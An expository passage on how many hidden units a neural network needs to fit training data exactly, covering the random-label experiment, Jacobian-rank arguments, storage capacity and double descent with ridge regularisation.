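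The smallest singular value of Φ is the right measure for bounding the weights, and in this example it shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smallest eigenvalue, which for a triangular matrix is its smallest diagonal entry, leads to reasonable bounds. It does not do so here, because it stays at 1/3 for two or more samples while the last weight doubles with each further sample.

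Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, measure a network's size by its total weight, the sum over its units of |aᵢ| times the length of the vector (wᵢ, bᵢ). In the three-sample example, the total weight is 107 with thresholds 0, 1.5 and 3, but only 25 with thresholds 0, 1 and 2. They also prove that, for some sets of n inputs of length 1 with targets of 1 and −1, a ReLU network with any number of units needs a total weight of at least √n/8 just to halve the squared error of a network that always returns zero. Fitting arbitrary targets therefore requires a minimum total weight, but this lower limit grows far more slowly than the weights in the example with badly placed thresholds.

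### Keeping the network flat at the samples

The slope of the three-unit network at input 2 is −11, so an error of 0.01 in the input changes the output by 0.11. Martin's 1991 report for the US Naval Weapons Center, *Low Sensitivity Interpolation Using Feed-Forward Neural Networks With One Hidden Layer*, had already shown how to make the slope at every fitted sample as small as desired. Martin also projects the samples onto one direction and sorts them, but uses sigmoid units such as tanh, whose output runs from −1 to 1. Adding a constant to the output again reduces the number of units needed by one.

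Each unit forms a steep step between two neighbouring samples, and together the steps make a staircase with the samples on its flat parts. A step raises the unit's output by about 2, so its output weight is roughly half the difference between the two targets. An exact fit requires inverting a matrix, but this matrix approaches twice the identity as the hidden weights grow, so the half-differences can fit the targets to any desired accuracy without an inversion. Martin centres each step a short distance below the upper of its two samples. As the hidden weights grow, the steps narrow and this distance shrinks, but slowly enough that the slope at both samples falls to zero.

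In one example, the inputs are 0, 1, 1.1 and 2, with targets 0, 1, −1 and 0. Martin asks for errors and slopes below 0.001 at all four samples and obtains hidden weights of 13.57, 230 and 13.57, with output weights ½, −1 and ½. The weight of 230 produces the step between 1 and 1.1. Small input errors at the samples change the output little, and an input of 1.04 instead of 1 still gives 0.98. The output is much more sensitive between the samples. Near 1.05 its slope is about −230, whereas a straight line between the two samples would have a slope of −20.

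A small slope at a sample is also a poor guide to how far the input can move before the output becomes wrong. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) studies networks that must stay correct throughout a ball around each sample. Suppose the origin has one label, and the d points with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0 have another. Balls of any radius below 0.5 around these points do not overlap. But if all hidden units share a direction v of length 1, some coordinate of v is at most 1/√d in size. Moving the corresponding point and the origin towards each other along v, by at most 1/(2√d) each, gives them the same value of v·x and so the same output. With d = 2,352, the radius can therefore be at most about 0.01. For a radius of 0.25, the paper's general bound requires a first hidden layer of at least d/4 units, or 588.

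### The random-label experiment

Zhang and colleagues designed their ReLU network to accompany an experiment on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained several standard networks with the same settings as for the true labels. Because random labels are unrelated to the images, a network can reach a low training error only by memorising the labels. Inception and Alexnet in the table are small versions of well-known image classifiers. The table gives the percentage of images each network misclassified after training without weight decay or altered copies of the images.

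| Network | Parameters | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.25% | 0% | 90.22% |
| Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 23.93% | 0.18% | 90.14% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 47.61% | 0% | 89.52% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 49.49% | 0.66% | 89.39% |

Random guessing gives a test error of 90%. The paper summarises the training error on random labels as zero, but the network with one hidden layer still misclassified about 330 of the 50,000 images. Training took a small constant factor longer than with true labels. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. When only some labels were random, the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of about 1.28 million random labels from a thousand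 classes.

The experiment undermined a common explanation of why networks predict well. Many theories bound the gap between training and test error by a measure of how many different labellings a type of network can fit. This measure is the same for true and random labels, so any valid bound based on it must allow for the 90% test error on random labels and cannot explain the 14% error on true ones. In the 2017 version, Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a formal measure by which such large networks count as simple. They also argued that what makes networks easy to train cannot be what makes them predict well, because training was easy on random labels too.

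A 2026 retrospective, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, admits that its title exaggerates. It notes that the argument excludes only measures that ignore the data, so a measure that uses the labels could still distinguish the two cases.

In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) republished the paper with a short survey of later work. They still distinguished between how easily a network trains and how well it predicts, and reported progress on tighter bounds and on how training algorithms favour some exact fits over others. They also cited double descent as evidence that fitting every training example, including noisy ones, need not spoil predictions. They wrote that a full mathematical explanation was still a challenge.

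The hand-built network cannot explain the bottom row of the table, where a single hidden layer had only one unit for every 98 images. Fitting ten outputs on each of 50,000 images means solving 500,000 equations, and 512 units with fixed hidden weights would supply only about 5,000 unknowns. Training also adjusted the hidden weights, which raised the number of unknowns to 1.2 million.

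## Trained hidden weights and how few units suffice

When training adjusts the hidden weights as well as the output weights, each unit supplies d + 2 unknowns instead of one. Width n is still sufficient, because training can leave the hidden weights unchanged, but it is far more than necessary. Counting unknowns suggests that about n/(d + 2) units might be enough. For smooth activation functions and generic data, the number of units needed is between n/(d + 2) and roughly twice that.

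Researchers usually state such results in terms of a network's memory capacity, the largest n such that the network can fit every list of n targets on generic inputs. A network with N random units and trained output weights has a capacity of N. Madden and Thrampoulidis prove that the capacity with all weights trained is at least Nd/2 when N is even, and at most N(d + 2).

### Two units for three samples

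Take the inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) with the targets 3, −1 and 2. Let each hidden unit compute exp(w·x), without a bias. With random fixed weights, the network needs three units to fit the targets. With trained weights, two units are enough, but one is not, because its output has the same sign on every sample.

A single unit with output weight 1 outputs exp(wₖ) on the k-th sample, so it returns 1 on every sample when its three hidden weights are zero. Small changes in those weights can move the three outputs independently to any values near 1. The targets (3, −1, 2) are not near 1, but the point one tenth of the way to them from (1, 1, 1) is. The hidden weights 0.182, −0.223 and 0.095 produce that point, (1.2, 0.8, 1.1).

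If we change this unit's output weight to 10 and add a second unit with the original hidden weights of zero and an output weight of −9, the network returns 12 − 9 = 3, 8 − 9 = −1 and 11 − 9 = 2, as required. The same two steps work in any dimension, so two units can fit any 784 targets on the 784 inputs that have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

The two units have similar hidden weights and large output weights of opposite sign, so together they act like a derivative. For a small ε,

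[g((w + εu)·x) − g(w·x)]/ε ≈ g′(w·x)(u·x).

The right-hand side is linear in u, which has d entries. The pair of units therefore provides about d unknowns that behave like those of a linear system, whereas two units with fixed hidden weights provide only two.

### The rank of the Jacobian

For larger data sets, the question is which outputs small changes in the hidden weights can reach. The Jacobian is a table of the rates at which the outputs change. It has n rows and Nd columns, and its entry for sample j and the k-th input weight of unit i is

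aᵢ g′(wᵢ·xⱼ + bᵢ) xⱼₖ.

Each unit contributes d columns to the Jacobian but only one to Φ. If the Jacobian has rank n, small changes in the hidden weights can move the n outputs to any point in some small ball around their current values. In the example, the Jacobian at the starting weights was the 3 × 3 identity matrix.

Madden and Thrampoulidis prove that, for generic weights and inputs, the rank is the smaller of Nd and n if the activation function is analytic and not a polynomial. Their main proof compares coefficients in the determinants of submatrices. An appendix gives a shorter argument that reduces the problem to the theorem about random hidden layers. They credit this argument to *When expressivity meets trainability*, a 2021 paper by another group.

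Suppose that n is a multiple of d and that the samples are divided into d groups of equal size, where the samples in group k are zero in every coordinate except the k-th. The weights on input k then affect only group k, so the Jacobian splits into d separate blocks, each with n/d rows and N columns. Dividing each row by its non-zero input and each column by its output weight does not change the rank, and it turns each block into the hidden output matrix of a network with one input and the activation function g′. Since g′ is also analytic and not a polynomial, each block has rank N or n/d, whichever is smaller, for almost all weights. The rank of the whole Jacobian is therefore the smaller of Nd and n. The determinants are analytic in the weights and inputs, so the Jacobian has the same rank for almost all weights and data sets.

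Madden and Thrampoulidis also give a rank formula for polynomial activation functions, but they overlook some exceptions. For g(t) = t² with two units, three inputs and six samples, the formula gives rank 6. However, moving w₁ in the direction w₂/a₁ and w₂ in the direction −w₁/a₂ changes no output to first order, so the rank is at most 5.

### From nearby outputs to all targets

The step from the Jacobian to an exact fit follows the example. Take half the network, with N/2 units, at weights where its Jacobian has rank n, and let F₀ be the list of its outputs. For a small enough ε, some nearby hidden weights give the outputs

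F = F₀ + ε(y − F₀).

Solving for the targets gives

y = F/ε − (1 − ε)F₀/ε.

The full network can compute the right-hand side if half of its units use the new hidden weights, with output weights divided by ε, and the other half use the old hidden weights, with output weights multiplied by −(1 − ε)/ε. The half-sized network needs (N/2)d ≥ n for its Jacobian to have rank n, which gives the condition Nd ≥ 2n with N even.

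The activation function only has to be analytic and non-polynomial near one point, because the biases can keep every unit close to that point. This covers tanh, the sigmoid and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU). The paper's abstract lists ReLU among the functions that are analytic at a point, but near any such point ReLU is a straight line. The theorem's condition for polynomials then requires d ≥ n, so ReLU needs a separate argument.

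The method can produce large weights. In the three-sample example, any ε below ½ works, so the output weights can be close to 2 and −1. If the Jacobian is nearly singular, ε may have to be tiny, which makes the output weights huge. The proof shows only that a fit exists. The later section on gradient descent covers whether training finds one.

In *Size of multilayer networks for exact learning*, Elisseeff and Paugam-Moisy used the same two steps in the 1990s for sigmoid and Gaussian units. They found that a network with one output and no biases needs at least n/(d + 1) units, rounded up, and that twice that number is sufficient. They remarked that the proof is not constructive enough to serve as a training method.

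### Too few parameters

The upper limit on capacity comes from the full Jacobian, which has a column for every parameter, including biases and output weights. If N(d + 2) is less than n, this matrix has fewer than n columns, so its rank is below n everywhere. By Sard's theorem, the outputs a smooth function produces at such points form a set of measure zero. The network therefore fails to fit almost every list of targets exactly, whatever the inputs.

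Madden and Thrampoulidis assume a continuously differentiable activation function to rule out cases like Peano's curve, a continuous curve that fills a square. The conclusion also holds for ReLU, even though it is not continuously differentiable. For a given set of samples, the parameter space divides into finitely many regions according to which units are active on which samples. Within each region the outputs are polynomials in the parameters, so Sard's theorem applies there, and the union of finitely many sets of measure zero also has measure zero.

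### Slabs and ReLU units

The sufficient width for ReLU builds on an older construction for yes-or-no labels. *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* (Baum, 1988) used threshold units, which return 1 if v·x exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. If the samples are in general position, a hyperplane through any d of them misses all the others, so a thin slab around it contains only those d samples. The network subtracts the outputs of two threshold units, one switching on at each face of the slab, to get 1 inside the slab and 0 outside. Covering the smaller class with such slabs takes about n/d units, and Baum's exact count is n/d rounded up. The previous result needed n − 1.

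Bubeck and colleagues extended this idea to ReLU units and real targets. Within each slab, the network must now return d different numbers. A linear function u·x can do this, because finding u means solving d equations in d unknowns. To switch this function on at one face of the slab, where v·x passes a threshold t, the network uses two ReLU units:

[max((v + δu)·x − t, 0) − max(v·x − t, 0)]/δ.

If δ is small enough, every sample activates both units or neither, and the expression equals exactly u·x or 0. Each slab has two faces and each face needs two units, so the total is 4⌈n/d⌉ units, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

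### The numbers for 10,000 samples

For 10,000 samples with 784 inputs each, the size of a 28 × 28 image, and a single output, the results are as follows.

| Network | Hidden units | Trained parameters | Can it fit every list of targets on generic inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hidden weights, analytic activation | 10,000 | 10,000 | Yes, and no fewer units can |
| All weights trained, smooth activation | 12 | 9,432 | No |
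| All weights trained, smooth activation | 13 to 25 | 10,218 to 19,650 | The two bounds do not decide |
| All weights trained, analytic activation | 26 | 20,436 | Yes |
| All weights trained, ReLU | 52 | 40,872 | Yes |

The width of 26 comes from the rank theorem. With 13 units there are 13 × 784 = 10,192 columns, just enough for rank 10,000, and the construction then doubles the number of units. For the widths in between, having more parameters than samples does not guarantee a fit, as the single-unit examples showed.

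With K outputs, Madden and Thrampoulidis show that a network cannot fit arbitrary targets if N(d + K + 1) is less than nK. A sufficient width can be found by giving each output its own group of units. The random-label experiment in the previous section had 50,000 images of 2,352 numbers each and ten outputs, so at least 212 units are necessary. With an analytic activation function and generic inputs, 44 units per output, or 440 in total, are sufficient, and the network in that experiment had 512. With ReLU, the slab construction would need 88 units per output, or 880 in total, so it does not guarantee an exact fit with 512. When K is more than half of d, using n units with fixed hidden weights takes fewer units than giving each output its own group.

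### Real images are not generic

These widths suffice for all inputs except a set of zero volume, but photographs and scanned digits do not fill the space of possible images, so they can be among the exceptions. If a pixel is blank in every image, its weights never affect the output, so their columns in the Jacobian contain only zeros. If 84 of the 784 pixels were always blank, each unit would contribute 700 useful columns, and the guaranteed width for 10,000 samples would rise from 26 to 30.

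In the extreme case where all samples lie on a straight line, a ReLU network may need n − 2 units whatever the input dimension, as the previous section showed. For 10,000 samples with 784 inputs each, that is 9,998 units instead of 52.

Madden and Thrampoulidis suggest testing a particular data set by drawing random hidden weights for half of the units, scaling them so that every unit stays in the region where the activation function is analytic, and computing the rank of the Jacobian. If the rank is n, the full network can fit any targets on those inputs. A lower rank does not prove that an exact fit is impossible, because the test leaves out the biases and output weights, which can also be adjusted. Full rank does not guarantee reasonable weights either, since two nearly identical images produce nearly identical rows in the Jacobian. The later section on a fully trained network describes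 where the threshold appears in practice for handwritten digits.

### The set of exact fits

With fixed hidden weights and N > n, the exact fits form a flat set of dimension N − n. When training adjusts all P parameters, the set is usually curved. At an exact fit where the Jacobian has rank n, each sample removes one independent direction of movement, and the remaining P − n directions leave all the training outputs unchanged to first order. By the implicit function theorem, the exact fits nearby form a smooth surface of dimension P − n.

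The single ReLU unit from the first section is the simplest example. It has three parameters and fits the targets 1 at x = 1 and 3 at x = 2. Its output is a·max(wx + b, 0), so an exact fit requires aw = 2 and ab = −1 with a positive. The solutions are (w, b, a) = (2/a, −1/a, a), which form a curve of dimension 3 − 2 = 1.

*The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) proves the general result for networks with more parameters than samples. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) restates it for smooth activation functions. With P parameters, n samples and K outputs, the set of exact fits has dimension P − nK, though the data may first need an arbitrarily small change. This change may be needed because Sard's theorem guarantees that the Jacobian has full rank at every exact fit only for almost every list of targets.

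The rank condition can fail, for example when all targets are zero. Setting every output weight to zero then fits the targets, whatever the hidden weights and biases are, so these fits form a set of dimension N(d + 1). For 26 units with 784 inputs this is 20,410, although P − n is only 10,436 for 10,000 samples. The condition fails at these fits because changing the hidden weights has no effect when the output weights are zero, so only the 26 columns for the output weights can be nonzero.

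The dimension theorem does not guarantee that exact fits exist. The 2018 paper showed that they do if the last hidden layer has more than n units, and the 2020 paper suggested that much smaller widths would suffice. The bound Nd ≥ 2n confirms this for two-layer networks.

*Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026) likewise counts at least P − n free directions. Moving along them does not always change the predictions on new inputs. Every point on the curve for the single ReLU unit gives the same function, max(2x − 1, 0), because multiplying the hidden weights by a positive number and dividing the output weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged. A network with N ReLU units has N such rescaling directions. In the 52-unit network above, they account for only 52 of 30,872 dimensions, which leaves many dimensions along which fits can differ away from the samples.

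### Labels instead of exact targets

Classification asks for less than an exact fit. If the labels are 1 and −1, the output f(xⱼ) only has to have the same sign as yⱼ:

yⱼ f(xⱼ) > 0 for every sample.

These are inequalities. Each one cuts away part of the volume of the solution set but, unlike an equation, does not reduce its dimension. A network can therefore satisfy more inequalities than it has parameters.

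The simplest case is the perceptron, a single threshold unit with d weights and no bias. For n samples in general position, Cover's 1965 count of the labellings it can produce is

2[C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)],

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. With two weights and four samples, this is 2(1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible labellings. At n = 2d the count is always exactly half of the total. When d is large, the proportion falls from nearly one to nearly zero around this point, so a perceptron can learn about two random labels per weight.

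Physicists call this ratio the storage capacity. Unlike memory capacity, it assumes binary targets and only requires the network to fit most random labellings, not all. Nishiyama and Ohzeki (2024), in *Solution Space and Storage Capacity of Fully Connected Two-Layer Neural Networks*, calculated it for wide two-layer networks with many more inputs than hidden units. Half the output weights are fixed at 1 and half at −1, and only the hidden weights change. They obtained 3.812 labels per weight for ReLU, 4.186 for the error function (a smooth step similar to tanh), and 3.375 for g(t) = t².

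At 3.812 labels per weight, 10,000 random labels would take about 2,600 hidden weights, which is four units with 784 inputs each when rounded up. This estimate is rough because the calculation assumes many units. Baum's construction uses 13 units for the same number of samples, but it works for every labelling.

These values come from the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials that nobody has fully justified mathematically. The method uses a series of increasingly fine approximations, and the figures above come from the second. Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2025), in *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*, computed the limit of this series for a simpler network, in which each hidden unit receives a separate share of the inputs. For ReLU, the capacity was 2.934 in the first approximation, 2.664 in the second and 2.650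 in the limit. For the fully connected network, the first two approximations give 5.504 and 3.812, a much larger drop, so its true capacity may be noticeably below 3.812.

Nishiyama and Ohzeki also trained networks with 10,000 hidden weights on random labels. With ReLU, the training loss rose abruptly at about 2.5 labels per weight. This is consistent with the calculation, since weights that fit the labels may exist but be hard for gradient-based training to find.

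### Limits on the size of the weights

The requirement that N(d + 2) be at least n applies to exact fits. Without a limit on the weights, a much smaller network can sometimes come as close to the targets as desired. Consider a single sine unit on one input, a·sin(wx). For generic inputs, the angles wx₁, …, wxₙ come arbitrarily close to every combination of angles as w increases. If a is larger than every target in size, some w therefore brings all n outputs within any given tolerance of their targets. The unit uses two parameters, however many samples there are. However, bringing ten angles into chosen windows of 1% of a full turn each would typically require w to be of the order of 10²⁰.

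Montanari and Zhou (2022), in *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions*, show that bounded weights remove this loophole. They study networks of the form

f(x) = [a₁ g(w₁·x) + … + a_N g(w_N·x)]/√N,

where each wᵢ has length at most B, the average size of the output weights is at most B, and the slope of g is at most L. The inputs are normally distributed and the labels are random. The network must give every sample the right sign with a margin κ, which means yⱼ f(xⱼ) ≥ κ. As n and d grow in proportion with N fixed, the probability that any such network exists tends to zero if

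n/(Nd) > 2L²B⁴/κ².

With L, B and κ all equal to 1, the network can therefore fit at most two labels per hidden weight. For any fixed limits, the number of hidden weights must grow at least in proportion to the number of samples. An earlier bound allowed it to grow more slowly, by a factor of log(d/κ). The result requires a margin because, without one, a network could meet any limit on its output weights by scaling them all down, which leaves every sign unchanged.

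Bubeck and colleagues found that networks built from Baum's slabs have the right number of units but a larger total weight than necessary. They designed another network that, under further assumptions on the data, fits the targets approximately with both the number of units and the total weight close to the minimum.

### More layers

Additional hidden layers can reduce the number of units further, because two neighbouring layers of m units have m² weights between them. Madden (2024), in *Interpolation with deep neural networks with non-polynomial activations*, proves that with at least two hidden layers and one output, about 2√(2n) units suffice for large n, and about half as many are necessary. This improves on the order of n/d units in a two-layer network only when n is much larger than d², which is about 615,000 for d = 784 inputs.

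For a finite set of labels, depth can reduce the number of parameters needed below the number of samples. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* shows that networks with different combinations of width W and depth L can fit n samples, as long as W²L² log W is of the order of n(log(1/δ) + log C), where δ is the smallest distance between inputs and C is the number of possible labels.

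## Noisy targets in a model that can be solved exactly

If training changes only the output weights, noise in the targets adds the most error to predictions on new inputs when N is near n, and it adds less as the network grows further. If the hidden outputs are independent random numbers, the expected added error has an exact formula.

To keep the calculation short, suppose every entry of Φ is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution. Real hidden units do not behave like this, because their outputs all depend on the same d inputs. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) proves double descent for such Gaussian features, but compares them to white noise and notes that they often have little practical use.

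The targets are y = Φβ + ε, where β is the vector of true output weights and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The features are independent with variance 1, so the expected squared error on a new sample is the squared length of a − β, where a is the vector of fitted weights. The figures below leave out the noise in the new sample's own target, which would add σ² at every width.

### The error caused by noise

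Below the threshold, the noise ε shifts the least-squares output weights by (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀε. The expected squared length of this shift is σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹. The i-th diagonal entry is 1 divided by the squared distance from column i of Φ to the span of the other N − 1 columns.

Column i is a list of n independent normal numbers. Its part perpendicular to an (N − 1)-dimensional subspace has k = n − N + 1 independent normal coordinates, so the squared distance is a sum of k squared standard normal numbers. The reciprocal of such a sum has mean 1/(k − 2) if k is at least 3, and an infinite mean if k is 1 or 2. Adding up the N diagonal entries gives an expected error of

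σ²N/(n − N − 1) for N ≤ n − 2.

Above the threshold, the noise shifts the minimum-norm solution by Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹ε. The same argument, with the n rows in place of the N columns, gives

σ²n/(N − n − 1) for N ≥ n + 2.

The expected error is infinite at widths n − 1, n and n + 1. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) prove the formula for wide networks in *Two models of double descent for weak features* and credit the formula for N ≤ n to Breiman and Freedman (1983). The errors for 100 samples and σ² = 1 are as follows.

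| Hidden units N | Expected error caused by noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 99 to 101 | infinite |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

The network with 1,000 units fits all 100 noisy targets exactly, but the noise adds no more to its test error than to that of a network with 10 units.

Exchanging n and N turns one formula into the other, so the error also peaks as the number of samples grows at fixed width. More data can make predictions worse near the threshold. With 100 units, increasing the number of samples from 50 to 98 raises the error from 1.02 to 98.

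### Division by a small singular value

With one sample and one unit whose output on that sample is φ, the fitted weight is y/φ, so noise of size ε in y changes the weight by ε/φ. An output of 0.01 multiplies the noise by 100. With N units, the squared error of the minimum-norm solution is ε² divided by the sum φ₁² + … + φ_N². This sum is small only if all N outputs are small. The mean of its reciprocal is 1/(N − 2), which agrees with the formula for n = 1.

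With more samples, the singular values of Φ take the place of φ. Multiplication by Φ stretches each of a set of perpendicular directions by one singular value s, and fitting reverses this by dividing the targets' component in the matching direction by s. Noise has variance σ² in every direction, so the expected squared error in the output weights is

σ²(1/s₁² + 1/s₂² + …),

with N terms below the threshold and n terms above it.

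For large Gaussian matrices, the singular values lie roughly between |√n − √N| and √n + √N. With 100 samples, that range is 6.8 to 13.2 for 10 units, 2.9 to 17.1 for 50, and 21.6 to 41.6 for 1,000. With 100 units, the lower end is zero. About half of all 100 × 100 Gaussian matrices have a smallest singular value below 0.055, and the corresponding direction alone then contributes more than 330σ² to the error. The error is almost surely finite for any one matrix, but its average over matrices is infinite because singular values very close to zero occur too often.

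The sum of 1/s² peaks at N = n for other hidden units too. Adding a unit adds a column to Φ, and the old and new singular values interlace, so each old value lies between two neighbouring new ones. While N is below n, the new column adds a singular value no larger than any of the old ones. Once N reaches n, the number of singular values stays at n and none of them can fall. If Φ has full rank at each width, the sum can therefore only rise until N = n and only fall afterwards. The sum measures the error in the output weights, which equals the test error only when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. For correlated units, the two errors can differ considerably.

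The condition number also peaked at this width in Chen and Schaeffer's experiment. *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2023) shows that changing the condition number changes the height of the peak in test error. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2027) liken the interpolation threshold to the critical point of a phase transition because the variance diverges there.

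### Signal that the fit misses

If noise were the only source of error, the best network would have no hidden units. A larger network can help because it can capture more of the signal.

Suppose that D independent Gaussian features influence the target and that the network uses N of them. Let S be the sum of the squared true weights of the features in use, and M the same sum for the missing ones. The results of Belkin, Hsu and Xu then give an expected error of

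- M + (M + σ²)N/(n − N − 1) below the threshold;
- M + S(1 − n/N) + (M + σ²)n/(N − n − 1) above it.

The missing features are independent of those in use, so their contribution to the targets acts as additional noise. Fitting amplifies it in the same way, which produces a peak even when σ² is zero. The term S(1 − n/N) arises because the minimum-norm solution lies in the n-dimensional subspace spanned by the rows of Φ. Projecting the true weights onto a random subspace of this kind keeps, on average, a share n/N of their squared length, and the fit loses the rest.

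One of their examples has 40 samples, 100 features, a total signal S + M of 1, and σ² = 0.04. If features enter the network in random order, each carries 1% of the signal on average.

| Features in use | Missing signal M | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.68 |
| 38 | 0.62 | 25.7 |
| 42 | 0.58 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 0.40 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.63 |

The network with all 100 features beats always predicting zero, which no network below the threshold does. Belkin, Hsu and Xu show that, with features in random order, the largest network is best whenever the signal-to-noise ratio (S + M)/σ² exceeds D/(D − n − 1). Here the ratio is 25 and the limit is about 1.7.

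The result reverses if the most useful features enter first. With squared weights proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the best 14 features give an error of 0.079. Using all 100 gives 0.63, so the second descent ends at about eight times the first minimum. Large networks therefore help when there are many weak features and nobody knows which ones matter.

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) studies the same question for large n and N. In one of its models, the missing share of the signal falls as (1 + N/n)⁻ᵃ. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 and a ≤ 1.2, every width below the threshold does worse than predicting zero, while some widths above it do better. The error rises again at very large widths because S(1 − n/N) keeps growing.

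They also describe a case in which the target depends on a few hidden variables and each feature is a noisy measurement of them. A new feature then adds information about the same variables instead of a new weight to learn, and the measurement noise averages out. In the cases they plot, the error falls steadily beyond the threshold and is lowest for the widest models. Random hidden units resemble these features, since every unit is a function of the same d inputs.

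### From Gaussian features to hidden units

Hastie and colleagues prove that the Gaussian formulas hold unchanged for some hidden units when the inputs are normally distributed and the activation function's output has mean zero and no linear component. A suitably shifted and scaled |t| is one such function. As the numbers of samples, units and inputs grow in proportion, above the threshold the noise contributes σ²/(N/n − 1), the large-n form of the second formula.

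ReLU does have a linear component. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, cover ReLU and the other common activation functions. They draw the inputs and the hidden weights uniformly from a sphere in d dimensions and let N, n and d grow in fixed proportions. The table evaluates their formulas for ReLU with twice as many samples as input dimensions. The target is a linear function with variance 1, the noise variance is 1, and the ridge penalty, explained below, is vanishingly small. They conjecture that the limit as the penalty goes to zero agrees with the minimum-norm solution.

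| N/n | Error from the signal | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| 0.9 | 2.56 | 9.00 | 11.6 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 1.1 | 2.36 | 10.4 | 12.8 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.42 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| no limit | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The error again peaks at N = n. Below the peak, the noise column follows the large-n Gaussian formula, N/(n − N). Above it, the error from noise falls more slowly than with Gaussian features and levels off at 0.42, whereas Gaussian features would give 0.11 at N = 10n. The number of inputs is fixed at half the number of samples, so extra units add less and less new information.

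The signal column also peaks, although it does not depend on the noise. A limited number of random ReLU units cannot represent a linear function exactly, and the part they miss acts as noise, as the missing Gaussian features did. The error from the signal has a first minimum of about 0.88 near N = 0.4n and falls to 0.07 for very wide networks. Double descent therefore does not require noisy targets. *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* disputes an earlier claim that label noise causes the peak, because the peak also appears in experiments on clean data sets.

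When the noise variance is 1, always predicting zero gives an error of 1. No network narrower than the threshold does better, but one with ten units per sample does. Mei and Montanari prove that both kinds of error strictly decrease as the width grows beyond the threshold, whereas with Gaussian features the term S(1 − n/N) increases.

When N and n are only proportional to d, the network learns only the linear part of the target, so any non-linear part also behaves like noise. Mei and Montanari tested this with 300 samples of 100 inputs each and three targets. One was the first input, x₁, plus noise of variance 0.5. The other two had no noise and instead added (x₁² − 1)/2 or x₁x₂/√2 to x₁. Each of these non-linear terms also has variance of about 0.5, and the three curves of test error against width nearly coincided.

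### Ridge regularisation

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large output weights. It minimises the sum of squared training errors plus λ times the sum of the squared output weights, where λ is a positive number, and its solution is

a = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. As λ shrinks to zero, this becomes the least-squares or minimum-norm solution.

In each direction, ridge regression multiplies the targets by s/(s² + λ) instead of 1/s. With λ = 1, the factor for a singular value of 0.05 falls from 20 to about 0.05, while the factor for a singular value of 10 barely changes, from 0.1 to 0.099. The factor cannot exceed 1/(2√λ), so the noise cannot produce an infinite peak. But the fit keeps only a fraction s²/(s² + λ) of the signal in each direction, and the network no longer interpolates.

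Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, calculate the balance between the two effects for Gaussian features with no missing signal. The expected error is the average over random matrices Φ of

Σ (λ²S/N + σ²sᵢ²)/(sᵢ² + λ)².

The sum has N terms, and sᵢ is zero for i > n. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = Nσ²/S for every term, whatever its singular value. More noise or a weaker signal therefore calls for a larger penalty. With this λ the error becomes the average of

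Σ σ²/(sᵢ² + Nσ²/S).

Each term is at most S/N, so the total is at most S, which is the error of always predicting zero. For 100 samples, 100 units, σ² = 1 and S = 5, the best λ is 20 and gives an error of about 1.8. The unpenalised fit has an infinite expected error in the same case.

In the example with 40 samples and 100 features in random order, the signal from the features left out counts as part of the noise. The large-n formula of Hastie and colleagues gives errors of about 0.94, 0.88, 0.81 and 0.62 for 20, 40, 60 and 100 features when the best λ is used at each width. The error now falls as features are added, with no peak. With all 100 features, the penalty barely reduces the error, since the minimum-norm solution already achieves 0.63.

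Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally for models fitted to a random projection of Gaussian inputs. With the best λ at each size, a larger model is never worse on average. When the model captures all of the signal, more samples never hurt either. In an experiment with random ReLU units and 500 images of clothing, tuning the penalty well removed the peak seen in weakly penalised networks. Larger image networks in which all weights were trained gave a similar result, but no single λ was best for every size.

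Even with a tuned λ, more data can increase the error. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a two-feature problem in which 98% of samples show a noise-free feature and 2% a very noisy one. With the best λ for each sample size, the expected error still rises slightly, from below 8.157 with one sample to above 8.179 with two, because the same λ applies to both features.

In practice nobody knows σ² or S, but λ can still be chosen by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training sample's target from a fit to all the other samples and picks the λ with the smallest average error. Hastie and colleagues prove that, for large data sets with uncorrelated features, this does as well as using the best λ.

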